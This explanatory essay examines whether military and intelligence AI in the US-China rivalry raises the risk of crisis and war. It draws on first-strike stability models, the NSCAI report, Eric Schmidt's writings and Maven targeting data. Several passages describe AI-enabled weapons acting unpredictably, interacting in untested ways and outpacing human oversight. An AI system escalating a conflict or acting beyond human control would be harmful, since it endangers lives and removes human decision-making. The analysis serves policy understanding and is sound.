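# Military and intelligence AI in the US-China race, and whether it raises the risk of crisis and war

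## Crisis stability and the military rivalry between the United States and China

Military and intelligence AI is software that does work officers and analysts used to do by hand, such as picking ships out of satellite images, merging radar tracks, translating intercepted messages and drafting plans. The United States and China, nuclear-armed rivals that lead the world in the technology, are both bringing it into their forces. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued that this raises the risk of instability and conflict between the United States and its rivals, China above all. Judging that claim requires knowing how a confrontation can become a war that neither government wanted, a problem strategists have worked on since the 1950s.

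### A clash near Taiwan

On 2 November 2026 Taiwan's defence ministry counted 49 Chinese military aircraft around the island, more than on any other day of the year. The flights were hard to interpret at the time. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) records that the ministry announced no "joint combat readiness patrol" that day, although such patrols explained several of the month's other busy days. The ministry counted 31 aircraft inside Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where approaching aircraft are expected to identify themselves, but did not describe any of them as crossing the median line of the strait. Three weeks later, *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) concluded that China's heavy activity in the Western Pacific that autumn was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

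Suppose a Chinese drone hits an American destroyer east of Taiwan and kills some of the crew. American software combines radar, satellite and radio data and flags the movement of missile launchers on the Chinese mainland as probable preparation to fire. A decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the choice to a person, ranks a strike on the launchers first among possible responses. Similar Chinese tools flag American bombers leaving Guam and recommend dispersing the launchers further. The American software then flags the dispersal as more evidence of an attack.

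Nobody in this scenario wants a war, and people still make every decision. The software could make war more or less likely than it would have been in the same crisis without it. It could lower the risk if a tired staff used the same tools to establish sooner that the drone had lost its radio link and that the launchers were on a routine move.

### Stability and escalation

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first or is afraid enough to try it. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. Both prevent wars that start because one side is afraid to wait, but neither guarantees peace. A government may still choose war over something it cares about enough, a possibility that the roundtable essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*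 explicitly leaves open.

Stability between nuclear powers rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide this capability because they are hard for an attacker to find. A government that trusts such forces can wait out a false alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, written early in the missile age, the economist Thomas Schelling wanted forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" in response to a warning.

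Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and different kinds call for different remedies. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, RAND, 2008) sorts them by intent. In deliberate escalation, a commander knowingly escalates to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a warning, for example by ordering American forces to sink the ship that launched the drone. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other to see it as crossing a line. American aircraft might jam a coastal radar to protect the destroyer, unaware that Beijing relies on that radar to warn of nuclear attack. In accidental escalation, no authorised person intended the act at all, as when a software fault sends the drone into the destroyer. Deterrence can discourage deliberate escalation, but it does little about inadvertent escalation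 and nothing about malfunctions. To reduce inadvertent escalation, each side needs to make its thresholds clear. Preventing malfunctions depends on training, testing and control over one's own forces.

These risks do not require AI, and the two militaries now adopting it already leaned towards moving fast. The US Air Force commissioned the RAND study after a 2004 war game escalated out of control, surprising players and controllers alike. Morgan and colleagues found that American and Chinese doctrine both prized surprise, speed and deep strikes, and neither seemed to consider how an adversary might react to such operations in a limited war.

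### When striking first pays

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) illustrates the problem of mutual fear with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling reprinted the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

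A simple model makes the fear measurable. It rests on the comparison that Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, applied to the American and Soviet arsenals: the cost of striking first against the cost of waiting and risking an enemy strike. Let peace cost 0. A war that one starts oneself costs *a*, and a war that the other side starts costs *b*. The second figure is larger, because whoever strikes first destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise have hit back. Let *p* be the chance that the other side will strike. Striking first costs *a* for certain. Waiting costs *b* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs *p* × *b*. Striking first is the cheaper choice when *p* × *b* exceeds *a*, which is to say when

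*p* > *a*/*b*

If *b*, the loss from being attacked first, is 100 and *a*, the loss from striking first, is 60, a leader should wait unless the chance of being attacked is above 0.6. Suppose better sensors and missiles let the attacker destroy more of the enemy's force in the opening hour, so that *a* drops to 30 and the threshold to 0.3. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 0.4 waits in the first case, because an expected loss of 40 is better than a certain loss of 60. In the second case the same leader strikes, because the certain loss is now only 30, even though the rival's intentions have not changed and peace is still by far the best outcome for both.

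By contrast, well-hidden forces can raise the threshold, to above 0.9 if they reduce the loss from being struck to 65 while *a* stays at 60. Kent and colleagues accordingly found that weapon types and basing mattered more for stability than the total number of weapons, and that cuts alone could make it worse.

AI can change all three quantities. It may lower *a* by finding targets. It may raise *b* if a force comes to depend on networks that an opening attack would cripple; Morgan and colleagues already saw such a weakness in the American reliance on poorly defended satellites. It can also change *p*, which is always an estimate based on the kind of data that the software sorted in the Taiwan case. Better defences and better intelligence would have the opposite effect.

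In Schelling's model of surprise attack, two players' fear of each other leads to war only if the chance of an irrational attack is high enough. Each player has a fixed chance of attacking through error or irrationality, and both players know both figures. Peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. If each player has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, neither chooses to attack, and their worries about each other's worries add no danger. If one player's chance rises to 0.8, both attack at once, the steadier player to forestall the erratic one and the erratic one because it expects this. Where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, war is certain once either player's chance of irrational attack exceeds 1 − *h*, which is 0.5 here.

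The gradual spiral returns once Schelling considers warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence of attack, which makes it more likely to launch its own forces on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and tends to adjust in the same way, so two rational governments could frighten each other step by step. The alert threshold of a machine-learning detector sets the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

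### What the model leaves out

Besides striking first, leaders in a crisis can put forces on alert, move them out of harm's way, telephone the other side, back down or bargain. According to *Preemptive War*, a teaching text from Game Theory 101, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept but is seldom large enough to eliminate it. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) constructed games that stay completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. He concluded that strategists had focused too much on that advantage, which is one of several factors that contribute to instability.

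The model also assumes that *a* and *b* are known. Between countries that can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, the two are close together and both are appalling, so the threshold for a nuclear first strike ought to be very high. The gap is probably wider for a conventional first strike against satellites, air bases or ships. In the model, the incentive to strike first is therefore probably strongest in the early, non-nuclear hours of a fight over Taiwan.

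The model does not cover how the crisis began. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) uses a separate formal model to show that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply lowers the probability of conventional war, because states become warier of starting one. By this argument, a technology that made crises more dangerous might also make them rarer, though it would not reduce the danger once a crisis had begun.

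The historical record offers some support for the sceptics. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. Preemptive wars are therefore rare, but they do happen, and China and the United States fought each other in one of the three.

### The security dilemma

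Fear of a first strike arises during a crisis, but a slower process operates in the years between crises. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described this dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy before 1914 to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. The dilemma is more severe when states are more vulnerable. Jervis argued that states that a surprise attack cannot destroy have time and room for error, so they need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace.

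China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many in Washington think China is racing towards parity. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the force has instead followed its leaders' view of who their main adversary was since the 1960s, and that this adversary is now the United States. If Zhang is right, a larger force could make Beijing more confident that it can retaliate, and so calmer in a crisis, but also alarm Washington into building more weapons. The planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, creates the same problem in reverse, because a defence against attack can also weaken China's ability to retaliate.

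### The rivals and their tools in 2026

Taiwan is the most likely place for a clash, followed by the South China Sea. China appears to have finished building an artificial island there, at Antelope Reef (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, August 21, 2026*).

China would enter any such clash with far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts its arsenal at about 600 warheads, and *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2026) puts it at about 620. The United States and Russia each have around 3,700 to 4,400 warheads, with over 1,700 deployed, according to SIPRI figures reported in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. SIPRI points out that even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as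 either country, although by then it could have as many intercontinental missiles as either.

No treaty limits any of these forces. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic weapons and never covered China, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Researchers at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, say efforts to extend it failed partly because the United States worried about China's build-up. They doubt that arms control built for two superpowers can be adapted to three.

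Both militaries want AI for much the same tasks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists collecting and analysing intelligence, supporting decisions, recommending targets, command and control, steering vehicles and weapons without a human pilot, and routine office work. The two governments agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but most of these tasks come well before that decision and shape the information the human sees. Assessments of the resulting danger still rest largely on inference. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that evidence on AI in nuclear systems barely exists. It links the risk to second-strike capability, because the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to hand risky tasks to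 machines. By that reasoning, the state with the smaller arsenal warrants closer attention.

The meaning of "AI" has also changed since the debate began. Most of the military tools under discussion in 2021 were narrow. An image classifier trained to find aircraft in photographs could do only that, and its typical error was a wrong label, which testers could count by using pictures whose contents they knew. The language models of 2026 read reports in many languages, answer questions about them and propose courses of action in fluent prose. Agents, which are language models with access to other software, carry out chains of tasks with little supervision. The mistakes of these newer systems are harder to count, because a summary that omits the one report that did not fit, or a plan based on a wrong guess about what Beijing will tolerate, will still read well. In the Taiwan case, an older tool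 could have marked the launchers on a map, but a language model could be asked to explain what their movement meant and draft the case for hitting them.

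## What the NSCAI report and Eric Schmidt argued

### The commission and its brief

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defence act that Donald Trump signed in August 2018, and asked it to recommend how the United States could advance AI for national security. Briefing papers from NSCAI (2020) list ten items for the commission to study, among them how to keep a technological advantage in military AI and the risks of American and foreign military AI, including "escalation dynamics".

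Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, so Trump said in his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2018) that he would treat the commission as independent of the executive branch. Schmidt's vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. The members included Oracle's chief executive, Microsoft's chief scientist, the head of AI at Google Cloud and Andy Jassy, who was about to become Amazon's chief executive, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. All four companies sell computing services to the US government and stood to gain from faster adoption of AI. Another member, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office and had earlier worked on existential risks at Oxford.

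The commissioners approved their 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, by consensus according to NSCAI's *Preface*. Its main warning was that the United States was moving too slowly. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

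### The warning in chapter 4

NSCAI's warning about instability is in chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The commissioners first defended such weapons, arguing that armies could use them lawfully if they were properly designed and tested and a human authorised their use. They also thought better target recognition might save lives, citing a study of Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces killed or injured civilians.

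But the commissioners also warned that using these weapons without restraint could lead to "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". A system might fail to perform as intended, or opposing systems might interact on the battlefield in untested ways. People or machines might misread a signal or an action. The faster pace of automated fighting would also leave less time and space to de-escalate.

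All of these appear in the Taiwan case. The drone that loses its radio link and hits the destroyer is a system failure. The alarms that American and Chinese software raise at each other's precautions come from an untested interaction, and an officer who thinks launchers are dispersing because they are about to fire has misread an action. In the first-strike model, such errors mostly raise *p*, each side's estimate that the other will attack. Speed instead does harm by removing options that the model leaves out, such as telephoning Beijing or waiting for a second report.

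The commissioners cited no case in which AI had escalated a clash, and they did not estimate how likely such escalation was. The weapons they were writing about had hardly been used against each other in combat.

The commissioners also placed most of the danger abroad. They judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons. A 2012 directive requires senior officials to approve any lethal autonomous weapon before development starts and again before it enters service. The commissioners found "little evidence" that American competitors had equally rigorous procedures. They cited Russian ground robots that performed poorly in Syria and a Chinese armed drone, the Blowfish A3, which its maker advertises as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Neither Russia nor China had published anything like the American directive. But the commissioners acknowledged that any such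 procedures there were secret, which means they made the comparison without seeing them.

Even if they were right about Russia and China, good American testing would solve only part of the problem. Two carefully built systems can still interact badly, and the Pentagon can test its drone only against mock opponents, not against the secret software of the Chinese drone it will meet. Confidence in American procedures is also harder to justify now. A memo from early 2026 prioritizes faster adoption in pursuit of "Military AI Dominance", and according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), this would contravene the Pentagon's own standards on human judgment.

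### Why the commission rejected a ban

The commissioners opposed a global treaty against autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need to see a weapon's code at short notice and no state was likely to let them. The commissioners expected that Russia and China would not honor any commitment they made, so the treaty would restrict only the countries that complied. It might also divide the United States from allies who signed. The commissioners were open to rules on specific types of weapon if those rules became verifiable.

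Later that month, Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict* drew a different lesson from the same causes. It argued that system failure, unknown interactions and speed also make it hard to know whom an autonomous weapon will hit, whether or not it uses AI. It called for strict limits on the types of weapon and on where armies use them, with humans able to supervise the weapons and switch them off. It argued that internationally agreed limits would reduce the risk of escalation as well as protect civilians.

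The commission's objection about verification is strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons but weaker against some limits on their use. For example, a warship's crew can see how close a foreign uncrewed vessel comes, whatever code the vessel runs. The commissioners themselves proposed roughly this kind of agreement.

### Five recommendations

Their most prominent recommendation was that Washington should state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. They still accepted some uses of AI in nuclear command and control. In a footnote, they supported its use in early warning, where software that combines several sensors might expose a false detection by one of them.

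Such a pledge would be as hard to verify as a ban on autonomous weapons, but the commissioners thought it worth having because a country confident that its rivals are not building risky launch systems has less reason to build one itself. They called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but they were describing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check changes nothing. In an assurance game, such a promise can help, because fear of the other side is the main reason to break it. That plausibly fits nuclear launch, since a state that hands the decision to a machine endangers itself. It fits autonomous drones less well, because a state that secretly kept them might win more battles. The commissioners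 acknowledged that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order may want automation whatever their rivals promise.

The second recommendation was to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia in an existing dialogue and with China in a new one, though China had resisted a comparable forum for nearly a decade. The commissioners hoped for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for operating near each other. They also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", built-in limits that would stop a system from escalating in specified situations until a human intervened. A tripwire could restrain a drone programmed to return fire, but it would not help in the Taiwan case, where people make every decision on the advice of software.

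The commissioners' remaining proposals would take longer. They wanted common standards with allies for developing and testing autonomous weapons. They also wanted research on how to stop these weapons from spreading and on verification, for example weapons that keep authenticated records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a breach. The policy researcher Helen Toner also stressed the danger of these weapons spreading that week in a panel discussion at CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The commissioners cited as a precedent the electronic lock that prevents unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon, which they said the United States had shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They admitted that AI might have no equivalent, because a safeguard that makes a rival's system less accident-prone may also make it fight better.

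Several of these ideas came from outside the commission. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other research groups urged it to balance military advantage against the risks of arms races and unintended escalation. Michael Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) describes a meeting the next month between commission representatives and experts convened by the Arms Control Association. The experts feared that if commanders on both sides relied on automated command systems, the fighting could move faster than humans could understand and lead to early, unintended nuclear use. They asked for human control of nuclear decisions, for tripwires and for talks with Moscow and Beijing, and the commissioners adopted all of it in some form. Klare, who sits on the association's board, was still not satisfied. Two years later he wrote for the association that these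 "modest steps" filled four of the report's 756 pages.

### Schmidt's essay in *Daedalus*

In his *Daedalus* essay *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, Schmidt (2022) made a broader claim than the commission had. Chapter 4 of the commission's report warned about the unchecked use of AI weapons. Schmidt wrote that the adoption of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies "heightens the risk of instability and conflict" with America's rivals, at every level from activities short of war to nuclear escalation.

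His argument starts from the unpredictability of AI. Most military strategy assumes a human opponent, and experience helps predict what people will do. An AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets may not respond to signals or feints that would work on a pilot, and it usually acts faster than a person can think. Even its own side may not know what it will do, so when two such systems meet, neither government can be sure of the result.

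Schmidt's other premise is that rivals cannot measure each other's AI. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads, whose yields are known, but AI software keeps changing, is easy to copy once trained, and runs on fairly small machines. With present technology, it is difficult or impossible to show that a military does not have it. He reasoned that if governments can neither predict these systems nor compare them, their calculations about deterrence and escalation may be illusory.

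Unpredictability does not necessarily lead to instability, because a government that is unsure what its weapons will do has a reason to hold them back in a crisis. States in Trager's model similarly avoid conventional wars that might turn nuclear. Developers can also freeze a system's software before it enters service. This prevents the system from learning during a battle, which was one of Schmidt's fears, though it may still behave oddly in unfamiliar conditions.

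The essay then discusses conflict, starting below the threshold of war. Schmidt expected AI to help China patrol the South China Sea and consolidate its position there, and to make Russian disinformation more effective. Both would make US rivals more capable, which is different from causing a crisis that nobody controls. His cyber example is closer to such a crisis. An AI-driven attack on computer networks might leave a government no time to assess it, so the government might authorise software to strike back automatically, perhaps even before the attack arrived. As evidence, he cited NotPetya, Russian malware that did billions of dollars of damage around the world in 2017. But he described NotPetya as basic automation, and it did not start a war between Russia and the other countries it hit, so it is better evidence of how far malware can spread than of escalation.

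Schmidt repeated the commission's list of causes of conventional war, in places almost word for word. He added that the danger grows if militaries rush to field unreliable systems that their operators do not understand.

Schmidt's main nuclear example was that AI might threaten second-strike capability by helping to locate submarines and mobile missiles, which in the model lowers *a*, the cost of striking first. Just before giving this example, he called some of his nuclear concerns "largely theoretical for now". He mentioned AI in nuclear command and control only as a possibility, and he described the use of AI in nuclear strategy as still "nascent". He therefore had the least evidence for the nuclear risks, where the stakes were highest. He saw this early stage as a chance to agree on rules before either side had much to give up, starting with talks in which each country would tell the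 other, at least in general terms, what it was doing.

### Urging speed while warning about it

The NSCAI report and Schmidt's essay both call for the United States to go faster and warn about the consequences of speed. In *AI and Warfare*, the chapter just before the NSCAI's warning, the commissioners complained that the Pentagon was adopting AI "without urgency" and wanted its leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". They also welcomed software that would find and hit targets faster. A few pages later, they worried that competition would push states to field untested systems and to favour designs that react too quickly for human oversight. Schmidt's essay warns against a rush to deploy, but also calls for Washington to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

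A fair reading resolves some of the tension. The commissioners were probably asking officials to accept the risk of failed projects, not of war. A military can also adopt AI quickly for maintenance or translation and slowly for weapons. But the commissioners wanted AI in targeting too, and a department with a 2025 deadline has less time for the testing that chapter 4 relies on.

Schmidt and Work answered that falling behind would be more dangerous. They argued that the United States could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats unless it used AI everywhere. Defense One (2021) reported Work's warning that the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade. Applied to Taiwan, this is an argument about deterrence, because Chinese leaders are more likely to choose war if they expect superior AI to bring a quick victory.

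That claim is about deliberate escalation, whereas chapter 4 is about wars that nobody intended. Both can be right, because a faster American force might make a planned Chinese attack less likely and an accidental clash harder to stop. How those effects balance depends on which kind of war one thinks is more likely. Neither chapter 4 nor the letter compares the two likelihoods.

Klare criticized the commissioners for treating AI as the determining factor in future wars, a view in which he found a "distinct Cold War character." The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared their alarm about China to the old claims of a bomber or missile gap with the Soviet Union, and advised Congress to ask whether AI would determine the outcome of battles before paying for an arms race. If it will not, falling behind would do less harm, and the case for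 accepting the risks of haste is weaker. The commissioners had some grounds for concern, since they judged China already a peer in many areas of AI, but parity in AI does not show that AI wins wars.

The political philosopher Sara Van Goozen argued in Justice Everywhere's *What's the problem with killer robots?* that governments able to send robots instead of soldiers may go to war too readily, a danger the commissioners had mostly passed over. This too would lead leaders to expect to lose less by striking first, even without any malfunction or misunderstanding.

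### Schmidt's views since 2022

In January 2024 Schmidt spoke at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington. "Compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk," he said, according to Patricia Jaworek, who works for the group. He worried little about AI in existing nuclear systems because they still depended on floppy disks, which are hard to hack, but he expected modernisation to end that protection. He was more alarmed that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", a remark that shows his uncertainty but is not evidence that deterrence is failing. He proposed a "no-surprise" treaty under which countries would not test AI systems in secret, since a rival that detected a hidden test might react.

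By November 2024 Schmidt appeared to have changed his mind about a ban. In a discussion at Harvard, summarised in Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), he and the political scientist Graham Allison called for international agreements against automatic weapons that make their own decisions. The commission had rejected that idea when Schmidt chaired it. But the two men also cited Ukraine's drones as a reason for countries to rebuild their defences around autonomous systems.

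Schmidt has money at stake in that rebuilding. He leads Swift Beat, a company that agreed in 2025 to produce drones for Ukraine, and he took over the rocket maker Relativity Space the same year. He has also long had a voice in what the Pentagon buys. He chaired its Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on How the Pentagon Can Accelerate AI*. His line that "a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank", reprinted by Afifi-Sabet (2026) in *Quote of the day by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, is both a military observation and a case for products like his own. His calls for limits on autonomous weapons go against that interest, which makes them somewhat more credible than his calls to buy more.

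From 2025 Schmidt gave more attention to the most advanced AI systems themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argued that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reported that in December he called for limits on AI that learns on its own, and that he expected such AI within four years.

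In October 2026 Schmidt sounded more conciliatory towards Beijing. He told a conference in San Francisco that China was not America's enemy and that the two countries should talk, according to *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with good reason to pick out those remarks. The same month, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) summarised an interview in which he still maintained that states unable to adapt to the speed of AI would be left behind.

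At the San Francisco conference he also estimated that China was about six months behind in AI, down from one or two years not long before. He was speaking of AI in general, and the gap may be different for AI in fielded weapons. But if Pentagon officials believe the lead is that short, they will see six more months of testing as giving it away.

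## How AI shortens the time leaders and commanders have to decide

The NSCAI lists speed as a danger because a faster fight leaves less time to stop it. In a draft report quoted by The Cipher Brief, the commission predicted that AI would probably increase "the pace and automation of warfare across the board". But AI could also give a president more time to think by finishing staff work sooner. Whether leaders end up with more or less time depends on which steps between detection and an order AI speeds up, and on how each side uses the time saved.

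### From sensor to order

In the Taiwan case, missile launchers on the Chinese mainland start to move. American officers have to detect the movement, identify the vehicles, assess what they are doing, recommend a response, get someone to authorise it, and act. When NSCAI described this process in 2021, data passed from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. The commissioners expected AI to automate some of the stages in between. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of a 2017 project to analyse drone video by computer, now automates some of them.

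The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite pictures and now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. A satellite still has to pass over launchers before commanders can detect them this way.

To help identify the vehicles, Maven shows the image on the same map as radar tracks and intercepted signals. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, estimated that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Human analysts still check the software's labels.

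Assessment is harder to speed up. A language model can search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest what the other side intends. But an officer may need another satellite pass or a call to Beijing to learn whether the launchers are dispersing for safety or preparing to fire, and software cannot make that evidence arrive sooner.

Maven can recommend a weapon for a target almost at once because it compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. The request for permission to strike then moves up the chain of command on screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the older process as manual at every step, from collecting data to matching weapons to targets and seeking permission. A person must still give that permission, and for a strike on the Chinese mainland it would almost certainly be the US president.

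After that, crews have to load weapons and fly, and much of the planning for this is still slow. The US military plans its deliberate daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour timeline, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET found that the main obstacle to applying AI to this planning was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

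### The time budget

These steps use up the time available for the decision itself:

decision time = warning time − (time to detect + assess + convene + transmit)

The best-documented figures are for nuclear attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for an American response to Russian missiles. Satellites detect the launch after one minute, and by minute 4 the warning teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real. Reaching and briefing the president takes until minute 10. The president has to choose by minute 17, because officers need ten minutes to verify the president's identity, send the order and launch the American land-based missiles before the first Russian warheads land at about minute 27.

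27 − (1 + 3 + 6 + 10) = 7 minutes

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives a similar estimate of less than ten minutes. Estimates depend on what they include. NTI, which hosted Schmidt in 2024, allows only two minutes for the launch process of land-based missiles. Missiles from China would probably leave leaders a similar amount of time to decide, since they would also have to travel between continents.

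If AI cut the assessment from three minutes to a few seconds, the president would have almost ten minutes instead of seven. The extra time would help, but software could not add much more, because most of the remaining time is spent reaching people, checking identities and firing missiles. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, in both exercises and real events.

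AI does not make missiles fly faster either. It can, however, cut the warning that comes before a launch, while the other side's preparations are visible. Suppose American satellites can see Chinese launchers preparing an hour before they are able to fire. American staff need 5 minutes to detect the movement, 20 to assess it, 15 to gather the people who will decide and 5 to send an order. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare cases:

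| Minutes | Warning time | Detect, assess, convene, transmit | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| American AI assesses in 1 minute | 60 | 26 | 34 |
| The same, and Chinese AI lets the launchers fire 19 minutes sooner | 41 | 26 | 15 |
| The same, and they can fire 30 minutes sooner | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Only China uses AI, and fires 30 minutes sooner | 30 | 45 | none |

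The time a side has to decide changes by the minutes it saves minus how many minutes sooner its rival can act. If both sides save 19 minutes and China uses all of them to fire earlier, American leaders have the same amount of time to decide as before.

Software saves the most time on staff work, such as planning a strike and assigning weapons to targets, and the least on gathering ministers or consulting allies. Even with equal technology, a side preparing to attack may therefore save more time than the side that has to decide how to respond, which could leave the responding side worse off.

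### Maven in exercises and in the war with Iran

The clearest measurement of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held before the war. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to Probasco. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The exercises showed an impressive saving in staff, but the corps was firing at practice targets, not at an enemy trying to hide or to jam the corps's satellites.

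The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, was a much larger test. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Stanley later put the period at 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day. The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

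Stanley wrote to Congress that the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The seconds probably refer to single tasks, such as searching through images, and the hours to a whole plan in which aircraft, weapons and units have to fit together. The slower figure matters more in a crisis, because a commander needs a plan and not just an image with targets marked on it.

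The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, also spoke in March of AI systems working in seconds, and added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems. Stanley has since confirmed Maven's role, but the evidence that the campaign used Anthropic's language model Claude comes from press reports.

Some of the largest claims also come from the press or from unnamed officials. CSIS cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which an anonymous official says that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Multiplied together, those gains equal the fiftyfold rise in the headline of *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. If the capacity was 5,000 targets a day, American forces used only a small part of it in Iran.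 Cooper made a more modest comparison, calling the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

Software probably did not limit the pace. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported more than 2,000 targets after about a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. The rate dropped steeply after the first day, although commanders had the same tools. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. The war also exposed weaknesses in how the Pentagon plans its munitions, according to Defense One, and Stanley now wants Maven to cover supply chains too.

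All these figures come from a war the president had already decided to fight. They are good evidence that commanders can strike faster once they have permission, but much weaker evidence about how long a president would have to decide whether to give it.

### The speed dilemma

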